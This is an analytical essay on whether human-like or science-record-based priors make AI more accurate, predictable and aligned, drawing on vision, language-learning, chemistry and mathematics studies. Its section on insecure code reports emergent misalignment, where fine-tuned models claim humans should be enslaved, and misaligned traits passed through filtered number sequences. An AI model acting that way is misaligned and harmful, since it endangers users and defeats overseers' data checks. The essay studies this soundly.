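Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from computer vision. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist who learns little from a modern chemist's demonstration because the two group materials so differently. They measure this kind of mismatch by asking two observers whether one object is more like a second or a third, and counting how often their answers differ.

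Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering such questions, and the two disagree on a fraction ε of them. Compared with a student who always agrees with the teacher, this student needs more answers by a factor of at least

1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε))

The factor is about 1.9 if they disagree on 10 per cent of questions and about 34 if they disagree on 40 per cent. At 50 per cent the answers carry no information, so no number of them is enough. Above 50 per cent the factor falls again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can correct for it. The theory therefore predicts that models very like people or very unlike them will learn new categories from fewer examples than models in between.

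Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern when they compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity. They also found it on a set of natural photographs that most vision models misclassify. By the similarity measure that best tracked performance, the five most human-like models classified 60 per cent of these photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for the five nearest the average and 31 per cent for the five least human-like.

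The theory explains why performance recovers among the least human-like models only if those models disagree with people more than half the time. It seems more likely that some good models sort images differently from people. Nearly all the models in the BEiT family were very unlike people and still learned new categories well. Similarity to people accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well models learned from a single example, and mattered less for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures people had judged.

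Comparing existing models can't show that being human-like made them accurate. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) changed the models instead. They adjusted a large vision model to reproduce 4.7 million answers from people asked to pick the odd one out of three pictures, including how uncertain people were. They used this model to label 10 million further sets of three, then retrained other models on the labels.

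Before retraining, one of these models matched people's answers on 36 per cent of sets drawn from very different categories, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Afterwards it matched the majority answer on 66 per cent, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. The original model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and retraining moved them towards other animals.

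The retrained models were also more accurate. They improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had only one example of each category, and they gained up to 9.5 percentage points on the misleading photographs. This is good evidence that human judgements can improve a vision model, although some of the gain may have come from what the labelling model had already learned about images. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgement is full of flaws, so perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

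### Distilling a prior into a network

The retrained vision models learned from judgements about particular pictures. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) instead used a three-step method to try to transfer a whole prior over hypotheses to a neural network.

1. *Write down the prior.* Their hypotheses are simple artificial languages, each a set of strings generated by a rule. The rules combine parts such as "one or more copies of" and "either this or that", and a rule with fewer parts has a higher probability. For example, one rule requires an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B, which gives ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on.
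2. *Turn it into data.* A program draws a language at random from the prior and generates two sets of strings from it.
3. *Learn a starting point.* A copy of the network trains on one set of strings and takes a test on the other. The program then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would make fewer errors. It repeats this for 25,000 languages.

The network receives starting weights from which it can quickly learn any language that the prior makes probable, but it never receives the prior itself. This resembles Baxter's learner, except that here the designers choose the environment that the tasks come from. Ordinary pre-training on the same kind of data was a poor substitute.

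On 56 test languages, an ordinary network needed about ten times as many strings as a Bayesian learner to do equally well, while the distilled network nearly matched the Bayesian learner. When both networks learned English from 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children, distillation reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.66. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported a larger benefit for a small network trained on 1/32 of the text, where distillation reduced perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

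McCoy and Griffiths also checked whether the network had acquired the bias they intended. When they removed repetition from the prior, the network did worse on artificial languages that use repetition, as they expected. In English, networks whose prior lacked a rule for copying strings were just as inclined to predict repeated sentences as those whose prior included it, although McCoy and Griffiths had thought the rule would cause this tendency. They conclude that distillation reliably transfers a bias to the kind of cases used in the third step, but that its effects elsewhere are less predictable.

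*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method supplies a good starting point and not a prior, because nothing in later training keeps the network close to where it started. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network for only 6 to 15 passes through the strings of each new language. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network got steadily worse at predicting new strings, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

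They also tested a language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But with more than 38 As, it always predicted that the string would end too early. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

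The network did acquire an inductive bias, but repeated training on the same data was enough to erode it, whereas only new data can outweigh an ordinary Bayesian prior. A developer who used distillation to make an AI safer would have to check that the bias remained after any later training.

### What people expect of a language model

People decide where to use an AI partly by generalizing from what they have seen it do. To study this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. A statistical model fitted to these judgements predicted fairly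 well which answers would change people's minds, and predicted that wrong answers would do so more often than right ones.

A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with a single-variable one, which it will get wrong.

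Vafa and colleagues compared estimates of how people expect eight language models to perform with the models' actual answers. A model scored higher when people expected it to succeed on the questions it got right and fail on those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes are serious.

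The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is very small, though. Wrong answers are weighted so heavily that the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. On average, then, people gave each model roughly a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. Someone who gave every question a 62 per cent chance would also have scored about 0.38. The more important result may be that people had hardly any idea where any of the models would fail. Part of this could be an artefact, because the beliefs at this stage came from the fitted model, which may have smoothed out real differences.

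In a smaller experiment, participants saw answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a language model had given them, and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. Their confidence was a better guide to accuracy when the source was a person. This is the most direct evidence here that people find human-like behaviour easier to predict, but it covers only two subjects, and people may be easier to predict for reasons other than shared priors.

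One such reason is that human abilities tend to be correlated. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person but not in current AI. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not. In the marble example, people have learned from other people that each bag is fairly uniform, and they still assume this when dealing with a machine. Exams rely on a similar assumption. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people measures a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

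More capable models still fail in ways that are hard to predict. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent on 85 visual problems, including counting shapes and connected regions. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent. Fable 5's results in programming would not have led people to expect such a low score. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) finds that leading models still fail some tasks that people consider routine. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI* describes a study of 14 models by Rabanser and colleagues, in which accuracy rose significantly between generations but consistency barely improved.

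Today's language models don't necessarily generalize as people do, even though they learned from vast amounts of human text. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people easily extended grammatical patterns on the basis of form alone, whereas language models, to the extent they succeeded, relied on similarity of meaning. The failures of today's models are therefore weak evidence against human priors, since we don't know how human the models' priors are.

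A system can also be predictable without being intuitive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical method that estimates a model's underlying belief and uses that estimate to predict the model's choices. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate when the researchers changed the subject and the framing of the decision, but they were significantly less accurate for weaker models. More capable models may therefore be easier to forecast for someone with the right measurements, even if they still surprise everyone else. For some safety purposes, those measurements would be enough without giving the system human priors.

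### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The best-known evidence on whether human-like generalization leads to good conduct comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). After further training on code with security flaws, language models misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

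*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes later studies that produced the same effect by training three families of models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. These models could still refuse directly harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

On one reading, this result counts against human priors as a safety measure. The models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, yet a little training on a narrow task changed them in a way that Betley and colleagues call "unexpected". If learning from human text made a system's behaviour predictable, researchers who study such systems should have predicted this change.

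On the other reading, the models generalized much as a person would. The training examples fitted two hypotheses equally well, "write insecure code, and otherwise behave well" and "behave like someone who means harm", just as the three data points fitted both f₁ and f₂. Human writing has many characters who do harm in several ways, but few who secretly sabotage other people's software and are otherwise kind. A model trained on that writing therefore starts out favouring the second hypothesis, and examples that fit both do not change that preference.

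A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this reading. When the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become broadly misaligned. The code was equally insecure, but writing it no longer suggested bad intentions.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned, though that need not have been a human association between kinds of bad conduct.

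Human associations can't easily explain every case in which training makes a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. No human reader would infer a malicious author from such numbers or become malicious by studying them.

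The two readings are compatible. A result can follow from human associations and still surprise everyone, because the relevant association is much easier to recognize afterwards than to pick out from the others in advance. If the second reading is right, the human-like bias explains why the damage was so broad. A model with no notion of character might have learned only to write bad code. The same bias could also make good conduct spread from a few examples, so its value for safety depends heavily on the content of later training.

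### Which of these results concern scientific priors

Of the three claims, only the one about accuracy has direct support for scientific priors, and it comes from the equation-finding programs, whose results were mixed. The experiments on vision and artificial languages show that a suitable bias reduces the amount of data needed, but they don't show that the record of science supplies such a bias. The distillation method could be used to test whether it does, since the method works with any prior from which a program can draw examples. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) has already applied it to concept learning.

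Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that human ways of representing a problem may not help with protein folding or drug design, where a system should match the underlying physical or mathematical laws. This warning applies less strongly to a prior based on the track record of science than to one based on human perception, because although people proposed the theories in that record, experiments helped decide which of them succeeded.

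The closest evidence on whether people can predict AI behaviour is *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well language models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Human ratings of how difficult and how feasible each prediction was clearly indicated where the models would be accurate, while the models' own confidence did not. People can therefore foresee some of the models' failures on scientific questions. But some experiments are probably hard for anyone or anything to predict, whatever their prior, and this result doesn't show that the behaviour of a model with more human-like priors would be easier to foresee.

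The evidence on alignment is about associations between kinds of conduct, not preferences between theories. A prior fitted to a catalogue of equations contains no such associations, so it wouldn't lead a system to treat people well or badly. A system that learned its preferences between theories from scientists' prose would also learn associations about conduct, and emergent misalignment suggests that later training could activate the bad ones as easily as the good ones.

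## What the record of science leaves out

Experiments helped determine which theories in the record succeeded, but people decided which experiments to run, which results to publish and how to write them down. A prior based on the record reflects those decisions. If scientists have given a true hypothesis too little probability, or have never considered it, an AI that takes its prior from their record starts out underrating it too.

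### Experiments that chemists did not choose

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) measured this effect for compounds that combine metal oxides with amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. A database of crystal structures held 5,010 such compounds, made with 415 amines. The most popular 17 per cent of the amines appeared in 79 per cent of the compounds, so a prior fitted to the database would treat those amines as much more promising than the rest.

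To test whether popular amines are more likely to form good crystals, the researchers ran 548 experiments on 55 amines, with the acidity and quantities chosen at random. At least one good crystal formed for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 that chemists had rarely or never used. The difference could easily be due to chance, but popularity was a poor predictor of which amines would form good crystals.

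The researchers then trained simple programs to predict which reactions would work. One learned from 467 reactions that people had chosen and another from 370 chosen at random. On 110 new reactions, the first was right 69 per cent of the time and the second 79 per cent. Always predicting failure would have scored 63 per cent. The first program identified only 19 of the 41 successful reactions, while the second identified 35. The new reactions were also chosen at random, which favoured the second program, but a chemist looking for new compounds would still have missed many successful reactions by relying on the first.

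Both training sets included failures, so a record can mislead even when it isn't limited to successes. The chemists had run almost all of their reactions at the same acidity, so their results carried little information about reactions at other acidities.

Leaving out failures does further damage. *Rolling the dice again*, which looks back at the study, notes that the chemical literature mostly reports successes and that a model trained on such reports can't predict failure. *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025) describes a project in which a robot reconstructed some failed attempts to make a porous material. After adding these results to the data, the researchers found the best recipe so far.

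Popularity can also understate how good a choice is. Jia and colleagues mention that crystallographers reported using polyethylene glycol to grow crystals in 36 per cent of entries in a large protein database, although its true success rate is 59 per cent. Crystallographers may have tried other additives partly for novelty.

### Regularities of nature and habits of writing

Textbooks narrow the record further, because they are full of problems that people can solve. Most physics students learn that a pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the strength of gravity. The formula holds for small swings. For a swing of 90 degrees to each side, the true period is about 18 per cent longer, and calculating it exactly requires an integral that can't be written in elementary functions. A corpus of textbook formulas would contain the small-swing formula but probably not the integral.

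The number of symbols in an equation also depends on notation. The hyperbolic tangent of x takes two symbols, tanh and x. Written out with exponentials it is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which takes 13 in the kind of expression tree that equation-finding programs use. Physicists gave the function a short name because they often needed it, so a program that counts symbols would be measuring partly how the world works and partly which abbreviations physicists found convenient.

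The same doubt applies to the exponential fall in symbol frequencies that Constantin and colleagues found in physics formulas. They suggest testing whether the pattern reflects more than consistent units and human writing habits by having a program evolve formulas selected only for how accurately they describe physical data. If the evolved formulas had similar symbol frequencies, human convention would be a less likely explanation. They report that preliminary experiments support this.

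The experiment would be more convincing if it also varied the language. A program that starts with the usual operations and with quantities physicists have already defined may reproduce human habits without ever seeing a human formula. Researchers could give it different operations, or rescale the variables, as in Norton's example of replacing x with arcsin x. They could translate all the results into one notation before counting. If the frequencies still agreed, that would suggest they reflect nature. If they changed with the starting language, a prior based on them would mostly favour familiar notation.

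### Success without truth

The record also contains successful theories that turned out to be false, including some that relied on things that do not exist. In the early nineteenth century, physicists explained the attraction between oppositely charged bodies by an electrical fluid that gathers on surfaces. Other theories relied on an ether or on phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, uses such theories to argue against scientific realism, roughly the view that the success of mature sciences is a reason to think their theories approximately true and the things they describe real.

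Laudan also gives examples of theories that did badly for decades before scientists accepted some version of them. Atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it. William Prout's idea that heavier atoms are made of hydrogen faced apparent refutations for most of the nineteenth century. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years, until geologists accepted a heavily modified version in the 1960s and 1970s. A prior calibrated to geology's record in 1950 would have counted against Wegener's theory.

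This matters less if an AI only has to predict measurements. Bonk's index tracks success, whether or not the successful equations describe anything real. It matters more if people ask the AI what causes a disease or what is likely to happen under untested conditions, because a false account of the causes can fit all the old data.

Philosophers call the argument from past failures to present ones the pessimistic induction. The main realist reply is that scientists rarely discard a theory whole. Henri Poincaré's example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. Fresnel thought of light as a motion in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory replaced this motion with electromagnetic fields but kept the equations. Poincaré concluded that science discovers relations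 between things, and that these survive when our ideas of the things change. John Worrall argues that fundamental physics has kept its mathematical structure in this way for several centuries, according to an entry in the Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Social Sciences (2012).

If Poincaré is right, the programs that learn priors from equations use the most durable part of the record. But the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann objected to relying on equations alone. Equations can be revised too, and physicists had used assumptions about atoms to construct some of the equations that opponents of atoms wanted to keep. In the following decade, work by Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin on the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid persuaded one leading sceptic after another that atoms exist. That discovery depended on a prior over causes, which an AI with a prior only over equations would have lacked.

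Other replies question the pessimistic induction itself. Fahrbach argues in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* that if the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, three quarters of it dates from the last 40 years, and the failures of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries are a small and unrepresentative sample. Norton objects in *Realism* that the induction lets us discount the evidence for every present theory without examining any of it. Both replies support weighting each theory in a record by the quality of its evidence, instead of counting the phlogiston theory and the germ theory of disease as one success each.

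### Theories nobody had thought of

Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that it often wasn't. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of a theory that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. He concludes that we should suspect today's theories also have serious rivals that nobody has conceived.

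A learner can set aside some probability for "something else", but this only partly helps. To update that probability, it needs to know how likely the data would be if something else were true, and nobody can calculate this for an unstated theory.

Realists reply that far more scientists are now searching, with better instruments and methods, so fewer serious rivals to current theories are overlooked. Realists also expect theories no one has thought of yet to preserve what works in present ones, as Maxwell's theory preserved Fresnel's equations. These replies make it more plausible that current theories are roughly right, but they give less support to a prior for discovery, where the AI is meant to find the next theory. Newton's law of gravitation is still an excellent approximation, but no redistribution of probability among force laws would have produced Einstein's curved space-time.

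A universal prior over programs gives every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability, but some of these probabilities may be tiny. It matters a great deal whether they are small enough to have the same effect as zero.

### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose a learner starts at odds of a million to one against the true hypothesis. Each observation multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.105, which is 0.1 nats (units of evidence on the natural-log scale). The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the learner needs about 138 observations to reach even odds.

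| Initial odds against the truth | 1 nat per observation | 0.1 nats | 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand to 1 | 7 | 69 | 691 |
| A million to 1 | 14 | 138 | 1,382 |
| A trillion to 1 | 28 | 276 | 2,763 |
| Probability zero | Never | Never | Never |

Raising the prior odds against a true hypothesis from a million to one to a trillion to one only doubles the number of observations needed to overcome them, whereas making each observation a tenth as informative multiplies that number by ten. Even an extreme prior can therefore be corrected quickly if observations are plentiful and informative. If the correction takes 138 observations, a laboratory robot might make them in a day. At one clinical trial a year, it would take more than a century, and doctors might be prescribing the wrong drug all that time.

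A prior that does badly on rare problems can still reduce the total number of observations needed. If a record-based prior saves 20 observations on each of 99 ordinary problems and requires an extra 138 on the hundredth, it saves 1,842 in total. But this calculation weights every problem equally, and the hundredth may be the one that people most want to solve.

The table's figures also depend on every observation being relevant to the question. A learner that uses its prior to choose experiments may never run the relevant ones. If only one in a hundred of its experiments distinguishes the true hypothesis from the favoured one, 138 useful observations require 13,800 experiments. And if it can test only its thousand most probable hypotheses, the one ranked 1,001st is never tested. A small probability then has the same effect as zero, although Bayes' rule treats the two very differently. The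 chemists' habit of working at a single acidity had much the same result, though nobody believed that other values were impossible.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If AI follows the existing record, we might expect scientists who use it to crowd into familiar subjects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI, and another model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers that used AI and of papers that didn't, and measured how far each batch spread out.

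The AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range, and this narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many groups were working separately on the same popular result. But individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists.

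Scientists seem to have used AI mostly where data were abundant. A topic's popularity, original impact and funding explained hardly any of this pattern. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists are therefore neglecting questions for which data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

The researchers admit that they can't fully establish causation. Much of the AI in their sample was also older pattern-finding software, which had no prior learned from scientific theories. The study is therefore better evidence that AI follows the data than that it inherits scientists' preferences between theories. These two effects are connected, though, because scientists chose which data to collect partly based on past theories.

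More favourably, *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel in their subjects and in how they combine ideas, although the effect depends on how researchers use AI. The two findings are compatible, since each paper can be new in some respect while the papers as a group cover less ground.

### Using the record to find what people overlook

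A record of what scientists have studied also shows where they have not looked. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) looked for these gaps by building a network that links every paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A program then takes random walks through the network. It might start from a property such as ferroelectricity, pick a paper that mentions it, pick one of the paper's authors, and move to a material in another paper by that author. People studying the property are likely to think of the materials that the walks often reach.

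The program predicted scientists' behaviour well. In a retrospective test, it used only papers from before 2020 to pick drugs and vaccines that might work against COVID-19. More than a third of its picks entered clinical trials by the end of 2020, compared with 10 per cent for a program that looked only at the content of papers.

Sourati and Evans then reversed the method. They scored each hypothesis on how plausible the literature made it and on how hard it would be for people to reach, and combined the two scores with a weight β. At β = 0 only plausibility counts, at −1 the program picks the hypotheses people could reach most easily, and at 1 it picks those they would find hardest to reach. As β rose, scientists were less likely to make the proposed discoveries, and usually took longer to make the ones they did. But the hypotheses' quality, judged by physical calculations or by data on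 how proteins interact, held up until β was nearly 0.4. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3, and in the cases examined the average quality rose above that of published discoveries before it fell.

Scientists had apparently been searching too close to one another. An AI can thus learn from the human record without copying how scientists divided their attention. However, the test's quality scores came from established theories, so it could reward an overlooked combination of a known material and a known property but not a hypothesis that contradicts those theories. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls an AI that makes unfamiliar but understandable proposals a "cultural alien", and contrasts it with a "cognitive alien", whose predictions no human scientist could understand. Humans might be able to understand Stanford's unconceived theories, but a search through existing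 concepts could still miss them.

### The unit distance conjecture

A harder test came from mathematics in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős took a square grid and picked a distance that occurs in many directions. For example, two grid points are five apart if their coordinates differ by 5 and 0 or by 3 and 4. He then rescaled the grid to make the chosen distance 1. The number of pairs one unit apart grows slightly faster than n in this construction, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

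*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the model's proof that some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance, for a fixed ε greater than zero. In this version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. For the formula to guarantee even 2n pairs, n would need more than 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing points and counting.

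In their paper, nine mathematicians describe a strong shared expectation that Erdős's conjecture was true. Noga Alon calls it the common belief. Thomas Bloom thinks most people who worked on the problem tried to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The hint "look for a counterexample" would be one bit for someone who thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, and about 6.6 bits for someone who thought it 99 per cent likely to be true. Even 6.6 bits is little information, but experts who never got the hint had little reason to start looking for a counterexample.

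The model used largely human methods. Erdős's grid points can be treated as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with the integers of larger number systems and showed that a suitable sequence of ever larger systems gives enough unit distances. Mathematicians had known how to build such sequences since the 1960s. Arul Shankar calls the result "a very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one.

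Mathematicians had reasons for missing the counterexample. Will Sawin explains that the most natural generalization uses one larger number system at a time, and gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system is used. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but found the idea daunting because it often leads nowhere. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had set out to, but they had no particular reason to try.

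This is good evidence against the claim that an AI trained on human work must inherit the expectations of the people who did that work. Shankar reports that the model spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample. The model used techniques from the mathematical literature without acting on the prevailing opinion there. That tendency may have come from later training on problems with checkable answers, in which case training on text alone might have produced a more conventional search.

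### The Jacobian conjecture

The second case, from July 2026, concerns maps that turn three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. The Jacobian conjecture was that a single map of the same kind would then reverse it everywhere.

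The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

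Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), explains why the counterexample looked miraculous. The Jacobian determinant of a typical map of this size would have 1,329 coefficients that all have to be zero, but each of the map's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

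Mathematicians later found a more natural description, which starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear expression, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the two expressions have no root in common, the multiplication can be reversed locally, because it is still clear which factor is which after a slight change to the product. The remaining step is to restrict the multiplication to a set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found this step easy to verify but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

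These are familiar ideas, but the explanation came after the discovery, so we can't tell from it whether Fable followed a similar route. It is also less clear than in Erdős's case what experts had expected. Tao calls the conjecture notorious but doesn't say whether most people believed it. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude about this, and Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. A system that learns from a record can't learn from it about later results.

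Mathematicians already had two languages for describing the counterexample, and its simplicity again depended on which one they used. It would have looked like more than a thousand coincidences under a prior over lists of coefficients, but would have been much easier to reach under a prior over ways of multiplying polynomials.

Both conjectures also made it unusually easy to correct a wrong prior. One valid counterexample refutes a conjecture, however improbable it seemed beforehand, so the only difficulty was finding one. A new physical law has to gain support one measurement at a time. Wood adds that a celebrated success leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the record of AI discoveries, or from the record of science, without including the failures.

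## How the question could be tested

A comparison of priors is fair only if the historical record includes failures and ends before the discoveries the priors have to predict. Researchers could meet both conditions by splitting the record at a date, using either catalogues of equations or language models trained only on text from before that date. The record can't show how much a human prior hurts a system's performance when the prior is wrong, or whether it makes the system easier for people to predict. Researchers could test the first in worlds with invented laws and the second by asking people to forecast what the system will do.

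### Splitting the record at a date

Researchers could fit a record-based prior to the equations and failed proposals known by, say, 1895. For each law accepted later, they would then list every formula that scientists seriously proposed for the same measurements. The record-based prior and a general prior, such as one based on description length, would each divide its probability among the listed formulas. The list has to include the failures, because any prior would score perfectly if the accepted law were the only formula listed.

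The probabilities below are invented. In the formulas, x is the frequency of light or the concentration of a substance.

| Later law | Form | Record-based prior | General measure | Record's advantage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat radiation (Planck, 1900) | ax³/(e^(bx) − 1) | 0.01 | 0.08 | −3 |
| Photoelectric effect (Einstein, 1905) | ax − b | 0.60 | 0.30 | +1 |
| Enzyme reactions (Michaelis and Menten, 1913) | ax/(b + x) | 0.20 | 0.10 | +1 |

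The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The record-based prior does better on two of the three laws but does worse overall by one bit, so the three laws together are twice as probable under the general measure. Counting wins would not show how badly the record-based prior did on Planck's law.

Three laws are far too few. If the record's true advantage averaged half a bit per law, with a standard deviation of three bits across laws, researchers would need about 144 independent laws for the average to be twice its standard error. They would probably have to pool several sciences and repeat the test at several dates.

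Bonk's view predicts that the average advantage will be positive and will shrink if researchers shuffle the labels that show which of the old proposals succeeded. If a prior fitted to the shuffled record does just as well, the benefit comes from knowing what scientists tend to write down rather than what works. Defenders of a general measure expect an average of zero or less, and they should expect it in several reasonable languages. McAllister's account predicts good scores in settled periods and heavy losses around revolutions. An empiricist would expect both fixed priors to matter less as measurements accumulate, which researchers could check by scoring the priors again after 5, 20 and 100 data points.

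Hindsight is the main confound. People who set up the test today know which quantities turned out to matter, which scales make the laws simple and which problems had solutions. King describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered the forms of well-known laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. That is a sensible way to search, but it is hard to say whether it would have looked as sensible to someone who didn't already know the laws.

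Researchers can reduce the leakage of later knowledge into the test by taking the notation and the list of operations from textbooks of the period. They also have to label each formula a success or a failure as scientists judged it at the time. In 1898 Wilhelm Wien's formula for heat radiation, ax³e^(−bx), looked like a success, and the measurements that contradicted it came within the next two years. Labeling it a failure in the record for 1898 would therefore reveal part of the answer.

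Date splits have worked for other kinds of discovery, such as Sourati and Evans's predictions about COVID-19 drugs. *Hakken* (2026) ranks relations that later research might establish, and reports consistently strong results with cutoffs at 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) applied a moving cutoff to research questions in astronomy. One of its methods used GPT-4.1, whose training data end in June 2024. If the model had been relying on memory of later papers, its questions should have done worse once the cutoff passed that date. Later papers answered about 15 per cent of its questions from the earlier cutoffs, and the share did not change significantly afterwards. But the questions also scored near the bottom of the scale for specificity, and later papers engaged with at least 92 per cent of them whatever the cutoff. Later papers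 are likely to engage with a broad question about an active topic in any year. Scoring definite formulas avoids this problem, because a prior that spreads probability across the whole list gives little to the formula that succeeds.

### Language models trained only on old text

Prose can be split in the same way. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the model would start with both.

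In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that a language model would fail. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions, but that it has no mechanism for reaching those assumptions when observations are scarce. Recording only success or failure wouldn't tell us much about this, so it would be better to give the model hints one at a time and measure how many bits of hints it needs, as Gowers proposed for proofs.

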